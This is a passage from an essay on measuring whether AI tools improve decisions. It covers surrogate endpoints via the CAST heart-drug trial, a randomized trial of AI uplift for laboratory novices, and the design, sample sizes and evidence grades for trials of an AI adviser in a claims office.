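The bet depends on patients not faring worse when reviewers judge their clinicians' decisions to be better. Doctors call a proxy for patients' health, such as a blood test or a heart tracing, a surrogate endpoint. They have learned to distrust these measures, largely because of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are at risk of sudden death. In the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats and reasonably expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so by the intermediate measure the treatment was working for everyone in the trial. It randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

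After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two main drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the summary of the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the additional deaths came from the heart rhythm problems that the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped giving both drugs early and could not explain exactly how the drugs killed people.

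Measuring the heartbeats more accurately would not have helped, because the drugs really did suppress them but also had another effect that the heartbeat count did not capture. Other treatments have failed in the same way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* notes that fluoride made the bones of people with osteoporosis denser but increased their fractures. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a drug that brought more patients with severe sepsis out of shock within three days but increased the number who died.

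An AI adviser could have similar side effects. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on the tool for years might lose some of their skill. Ratings of current notes would not reveal that, and might even improve as reliance grew. CAST is not evidence that this is happening in Kenya, and the failure rates there rule out a large short-term harm. But CAST does mean that we can't tell from the ratings alone whether patients benefit.

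Some intermediate measures can stand in for the outcomes that matter. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives the example of high blood pressure. Lowering it brings patients no immediate benefit, but several large trials had shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of new blood pressure drugs only had to show that the drugs lowered it. An organization could likewise check once, in a large study, that improving a measure improves the outcome, and then rely on that measure. It would have to check again if the AI began working in a different way.

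Outcome trials also have limits, because their results may not apply to other patients or settings. CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied its result, without direct evidence, to patients with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, a trial of AI in Nairobi's clinics doesn't provide direct evidence about its effects in an Oslo hospital.

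### Novices in a laboratory

Biosecurity researchers ask a similar question but hope for a small uplift, because AI might help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. AI models had already done very well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own field. But test scores are an intermediate measure, and the outcome of interest is whether a beginner can do the laboratory work.

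Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting five tasks without guidance. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

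Only four people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly on any, and was further along at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

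On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group. Without that comparison, the 69% would look like proof that AI can turn beginners into competent technicians. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

There are two possible explanations for why progress on the steps did not lead to more finished work. One is that the AI helped people get instructions faster but did not help them get the details right. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others, but they requested the correct ones about as often, because the models frequently got the details wrong. Saving time early would add little finished work if everyone then got stuck at the same point.

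The other explanation is chance. Only nine people finished, so one more or one fewer in either group would noticeably change the comparison. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore rules out a very large uplift from mid-2025 models but not a moderate one, and I would not read it as showing that AI was useless. Because so few people finished, the measures of partial progress are informative here.

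Forecasters had expected much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), to predict the result. The median guess was that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it. Virologists were furthest off, guessing 40% and 30%. Experts had also overestimated AI's effect in METR's first trial of software developers.

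Tests on a computer gave a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That figure seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about 3.4 times. The gain was statistically clear by either measure. The two studies are compatible, because answering a question about a procedure does not require the manual skill, clean equipment or month of sustained effort needed to carry it out.

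The laboratory trial was far larger than its predecessors. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists two, with eight and ten participants. The first found no evidence of uplift. The second's results tended to favor AI, but it was too small to be conclusive.

The trial was also out of date before it finished. According to lessons METR published from a researcher who helped run it, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and cited this trial of mid-2025 models. Models have improved a great deal since, so the trial's low completion rate is weak evidence about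 what a beginner could do with a current model.

METR proposes to keep using quick tests for each new model and to run an in-depth trial about every six months to check whether the tests still predict what people can do. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. METR accepts that this schedule suits only models that a company can restrict later if a trial finds a problem. A company can't recall a model once its files have been available for anyone to download.

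Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure laboratory skill, and nobody can run an experiment in which the outcome is an epidemic. Parry and colleagues therefore asked their forecasters how trial results would change their estimates of epidemic risk. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would raise the estimated chance of a catastrophic outbreak of human origin in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. By this estimate, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. However, the same forecasters' median forecast for the AI group in the actual trial had been about five times too high.

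## Designing an evaluation that could show better decisions

Few organizations would spend as much as the biology trial did to test an office tool. Most can get a useful answer from their own staff and records if they settle a few things before they introduce the system.

### The decision and its errors

The evaluator starts by naming the decision that the AI should improve and the people harmed by wrong decisions. Suppose the claims office wants AI advice on its contested claims. Its reviewers decide 1,600 of these a month and get about 10% wrong. Wrong refusals harm claimants, so a trial that recorded only the office's losses would favor a system that refuses too many claims.

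The manager also has to decide whether to keep the system. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by specialists in experiments at companies including Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, advises organizations to ask what evidence would change such a decision. If a wrong decision costs £300 on average, counting both sides, and the advice adds £6 to the cost of each claim, the share of wrong decisions has to fall by two percentage points before the system pays for itself. A trial that can't detect a fall of that size won't help the manager decide.

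Amsterdam did this step well when it tested Smart Check, an algorithm that labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. The city wanted it to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform human caseworkers, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Before the live pilot, the city announced that it would decide afterwards whether this way of working was better for its citizens. The pilot ran on live applications from April to July 2023, with an employee checking the algorithm's labels. Officials had already found biased results in earlier testing and revised the algorithm. Some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot, and the city scrapped the system, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. A count of flagged applications would not have revealed these biases.

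### One main outcome, with a date

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a single main outcome, chosen before anyone sees data and recorded in a public registry. An evaluator who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" even if the system does nothing. A measure that combines several outcomes is fine if the evaluator fixes the weights in advance, for instance by pricing each kind of error.

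The evaluation should also set a date for measuring the outcome. If claimants have three months to appeal, the office could measure each claim's outcome 120 days after the decision. Analysts should decide in advance when they will look at the results. If they check five times as the data come in, and would stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Some newer statistical methods allow constant checking but give wider confidence intervals.

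For outcomes that take years to appear, Chou and colleagues describe a shortcut called the surrogate index. Analysts use old records to work out how early signs, such as complaints in the first month, relate to the later outcome, then apply that relation to the early signs in the trial. This works only if the AI affects the outcome through those signs alone and the old relation still holds, and the heart drugs in CAST violated the first condition.

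The evaluator should also write down which AI model the trial uses and try to keep it fixed. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of AI uplift, one of whom had noticed a public model refusing more requests after an update. If such a change reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system.

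### What to randomize

| Unit | In its favor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Gives the most information per decision, and nobody has to give up AI for long | Reviewers apply what the AI taught them to the cases without it |
| Person | People can reorganize their work around the AI | More people refuse, and a few unusual people can distort the result |
| Team | Colleagues can share tips without blurring the comparison | Most organizations have too few teams |
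| Date | Works with a small staff | Staff may save hard cases for the days when they have AI |

The claims office should probably randomize cases, since its reviewers don't choose them. This design also works where the law requires a human to decide. Its one condition, which Ben-Michael and colleagues state formally, is that the advice may affect the outcome only through the decision. If claimants learn that software doubted their claim, some may not appeal, and the appeals record would make the decisions look better than they were.

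Randomizing dates can turn a small office into a decent trial. In an example from the UK government guidance, 12 officers assess applications for 20 working days, and a random half of them have the AI each day. That gives 240 officer-days, or 120 in each arm, as statisticians call the groups in a trial. (The guidance says 60, apparently by mistake.)

### The group without AI

The evaluation needs to define "without AI." One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot. The comparison group in the claims office should work as the staff would if the office didn't buy the system, even if that includes using a chatbot they already use. The guidelines also advise giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features switched off for one. Otherwise the benefits of a better layout may look like benefits of the AI.

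Some staff will refuse to work without AI or keep their favorite tasks out of the trial, as METR's developers did. The office can reduce this by randomizing cases, or by promising everyone access afterwards. It could also follow a suggestion in the UK guidance and let everyone use the AI, but randomly choose who gets training and encouragement. Nobody has to give up the AI under this design, but it needs a much larger sample. If training raises the share of cases in which reviewers use the AI from 50% to 70%, the difference between the groups is only a fifth of the AI's effect, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many decisions as detecting the full effect would.

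To make survey answers more honest, METR has also proposed asking people what payment they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then really taking it away from some of them. If the researchers draw each person's payment at random and hold people to their answers, chance decides which of two people who named the same price loses access, so the pair can serve as a small trial.

Other participants will agree to the rules and then break them. Suppose a fifth of the AI group doesn't use the AI and a fifth of the other group secretly does. An AI that cuts wrong decisions from 10% to 8% would then appear to cut them from 9.6% to 8.4%. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people admit what they did. The main analysis should still compare all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned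 to. If analysts drop the reviewers who broke the rules, the groups will differ in the kinds of people they contain as well as in AI use.

### Judging blind

Staff know whether they have AI, but the people who judge their decisions don't need to. The office can remove names, dates and traces of the AI system from the files, shuffle both groups' files together, and give them to experts with no other role in the trial. AI-written notes can reveal their origin, so it is better to show the experts only the evidence and the decision. After judging the files, the experts can guess which group each one came from. If they guess better than chance, the blinding has partly failed.

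Two experts should judge some of the same files. The guidelines suggest setting a minimum level of agreement, such as 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians in the first Kenyan trial would have fallen far short of that. Practice on sample files and a clearer definition of an error can raise agreement before the trial starts.

An AI grader can reduce the experts' work. In prediction-powered inference, which Chou and colleagues recommend, a model grades every decision and experts grade a random subset. Analysts use the subset to estimate how far the model's grades differ from the experts' and correct the overall figure. The evaluator should calculate the correction separately for each group, since the model may grade AI-assisted work too favorably. When errors are rare, the model reduces the experts' work substantially only if it agrees with them closely. With an error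 rate of about 9%, a model that disagrees with the experts on 2% of decisions could cut their work to roughly a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but one that disagrees on 8% would cut it by almost nothing.

### Harms, rework and costs

Under the guidelines, researchers should list possible harms in advance, look for them in the same way in both groups, and report them all, including those that aren't statistically significant. For the claims office, these would include wrong refusals, complaints, and reviewers getting worse at judging claims without AI. To test for lost skills, the office could have everyone work without AI for the last week of the trial. Each reopened file should count against the group that first decided it, even if another department does the repair.

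An average can hide harm to a particular group. According to the guidelines, testing whether the effect differs between groups takes about four times as many cases as testing the average effect. The office should therefore pick the one or two groups it worries about most and include extra cases from them.

Costs are easy to understate because vendors' invoices show only part of them. The £6 per claim might consist of £1 in fees and 12 minutes that a reviewer, at £25 an hour, spends checking the system's reasoning. A manager who counted only the fee would conclude that the system pays for itself once wrong decisions fall by a third of a percentage point, when the fall needed is two points. Training, technical support and later audits also belong in the calculation.

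### Publishing a null result

Suppose the trial covers 3,200 decisions in each arm and finds that the AI cut wrong decisions by half a percentage point, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.9. The two-point fall needed to cover the cost is therefore unlikely, which is reason enough for the manager to cancel the contract. Many organizations would file this away as a failed study, but another office could use the result instead of running its own trial.

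Chou and colleagues recommend recording inconclusive tests and abandoned ideas along with successes, so that teams don't keep testing the same thing. Public records are incomplete. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, the researchers had published nine, had four under review, and did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons.

### How many decisions it takes

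For a share, such as the share of wrong decisions, the number needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares without and with AI. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 10% to 8%, n is 7.85 × 0.1636 / 0.0004, or about 3,200 decisions.

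For an average, such as items per day, the formula is

n = 2 × 7.85 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the daily figures spread, and d is the difference to detect. If s is half the average and AI raises the average by 20%, n is 15.7 × (0.5/0.2)², or about 98 staff-days.

Decisions made by the same person or team tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. If decisions come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the evaluator multiplies the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With groups of 50 and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is 1.98, so the trial nearly doubles in size.

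| What the trial has to detect | Size of each arm |
|---|---|
| A 20% rise in items per day | 98 independent staff-days |
| A fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 8% | 3,200 decisions |
| The same fall, randomizing groups of 50 decisions | 6,400 decisions |
| The same fall, if experts misjudge one decision in ten | 8,700 decisions |
| The same fall, if a fifth of each group does the opposite of what it was assigned | 8,900 decisions |
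| That wrong decisions have not risen by more than one point | 14,100 decisions |

The last row applies when the office hopes to gain speed and only needs to know that quality has held up, as in the Swedish mammography trial. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the sample size from 3,200 to about 5,400.

The first two rows both describe a change of one-fifth, but detecting it in accuracy takes much more work than detecting it in volume, which is one reason organizations report volume. A reviewer who decides 15 contested claims a day gets through about 1,500 in 98 days, so the volume trial would take the office just under two months and the accuracy trial four. The accuracy trial also needs someone to judge 6,400 decisions, whereas the claims system counts files automatically. At half an hour each, the judging would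 take 3,200 hours, or about two people's work for a year.

The office can reduce the number of expert reviews by having two reviewers decide each claim separately, with the AI randomly assigned to one of them. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, and the claim doesn't affect the difference between the groups, so experts only have to settle the disagreements. If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 16% of claims. The trial then needs about 3,200 claims, 3,200 additional ordinary reviews and about 530 expert reviews, and takes two months.

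Most uplift studies are much smaller than this. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' sample had 110 participants, though each participant can contribute many decisions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should describe how AI changes what people do instead of pursuing statistical power, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That is good advice for a study of a few volunteers, where watching people get stuck is more informative than a significance test, but the manager deciding whether to renew a contract does need a yes or no.

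### Cheaper designs and how they fail

In a staggered rollout, teams get the AI one after another, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended this design and noted that companies often release tools in phases anyway, so the experiment requires little extra. If the keenest team goes first, the comparison is biased. The order should therefore be random, but three teams have only six possible orders, so even results that match the rollout order perfectly could easily be luck. Five teams have 120 possible orders. Waiting teams may also start using AI on their own, and once every team has the system, there is no comparison group left for measuring its long-term effect.

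If the system scores cases, the office can use a cutoff score to decide which ones get AI advice. Suppose reviewers see the advice only on claims that score 70 or more out of 100. Claims that score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so a jump in decision quality at 70 is probably due to the advice. The UK guidance lists this method as regression discontinuity. It measures the effect only near the cutoff, and it fails if staff can adjust a claim's score to move it across.

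A random audit is simpler still: experts re-judge 100 random files a month without seeing the AI's advice. The usual mistake is to start the audit when the AI arrives. The office may then learn that 8% of decisions are wrong, but not what the share was before. Even with a year of audits before the AI arrives and a year after, the office could reliably detect only a fall from 10% to about 7% or lower, and something besides the AI may have caused it.

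Planted test cases are most useful when the errors that matter are rare. To detect a rise in the share of frauds caught from 30% to 40%, the office needs about 350 frauds in each arm. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, experts would have to investigate about 17,500 ordinary claims per arm to find that many. Staff could instead invent 350 fraudulent claims, but this fails if reviewers learn to recognize the fakes.

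The office could also keep a holdout, a group that continues without AI after everyone else has it. Chou and colleagues suggest long-term holdouts for measuring cumulative effects. A random tenth of claims is a better holdout than a single team, because the team's manager may leave or its workload may change, and the office would attribute the effects to the AI. At 160 claims a month, though, the random holdout would take 20 months to reach 3,200 decisions, and the office may have replaced the system by then.

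Before any of this, the office can record the AI's recommendations without showing them to anyone. Chou and colleagues describe such shadow tests for comparing a new AI model with the current one. In the claims office, a shadow test would show how often the AI disagrees with reviewers, and experts could then judge which was right. But it can't show what reviewers would do with the advice.

### Grading a claim

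A reader who didn't design the evaluation can work backwards from the evidence to what it allows anyone to say.

| Grade | Evidence | What it licenses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity count | "People use the tool this much" | Alphabet's 32 billion tokens a minute |
| 2 | Output count with no comparison | "We produced this many items" | Stripe's 1,300 merged pull requests a week |
| 3 | Output compared with an earlier period or with non-users, or staff estimates of time saved | "Output rose after AI arrived" or "staff believe they are faster" | Anthropic's eightfold rise in code |
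| 4 | Output or time in a randomized trial | "Access to AI caused this change in speed or volume, on this work" | The Copilot trials at three companies |
| 5 | Quality or outcomes, with a careful comparison but no randomization | "Results improved, and AI is the likely cause if nothing else changed" | The staged rollout to customer support agents |
| 6 | Blind-judged decisions in a randomized trial | "Access to AI caused better decisions, as experts judge them" | The first Kenyan clinic trial |
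| 7 | Outcomes in a randomized trial | "Access to AI changed what happened to these people by this much" | The Swedish mammography trial |

The order is only approximate in the middle. A randomized comparison of output counts can establish a cause but may measure something unimportant, which the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question". Measuring quality without randomization may capture something more important, but it doesn't establish what caused the change.

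The grade describes what kind of statement the evidence can support, not whether the AI works. A grade 7 trial may find no effect, or be too small to show whether there is one. Even the best evidence applies to one system, one group of people and one period. The guidelines therefore recommend writing "assignment to AI assistance caused an average change of" a stated amount, rather than that AI improves something. A reader should lower the grade if the organization chose its main measure after seeing the results, and ask for the uncertainty interval if none is reported.

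Some decisions don't need evidence from the bottom of the table. Chou and colleagues describe a sequence that runs from offline tests through live experiments to long-term holdouts, and note that many decisions can be made before the sequence is complete. For a trial of a meeting-notes tool that the office can cancel next month, grade 4 evidence might be enough. A system that helps refuse benefits needs grade 6 or 7 evidence, because the people affected by its errors didn't choose it.

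### When a count is enough

A count can give a manager nearly all the information they need, but only if the items are interchangeable, someone checks their quality, people are still waiting for more of them, and the next stage can handle the increase.

Suppose the claims office has 60,000 old paper forms to enter into its database. Staff used to enter 400 a day by hand, and with AI they enter 1,600. The forms are all of one type, and staff take them in random order, so the ones entered with AI are no easier than the rest. A second person checks a random sample against the paper and finds as few mistakes as before. Claimants are waiting for their records, and the database can take as many as the office enters. The fourfold rise in throughput is then very close to a fourfold rise in value, apart from the cost of the system, and a trial of outcomes would be a waste of money.

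These conditions may not last. At 1,600 forms a day, the office will finish the backlog in 38 working days. After that, a faster system can enter only the forms that arrive each morning.
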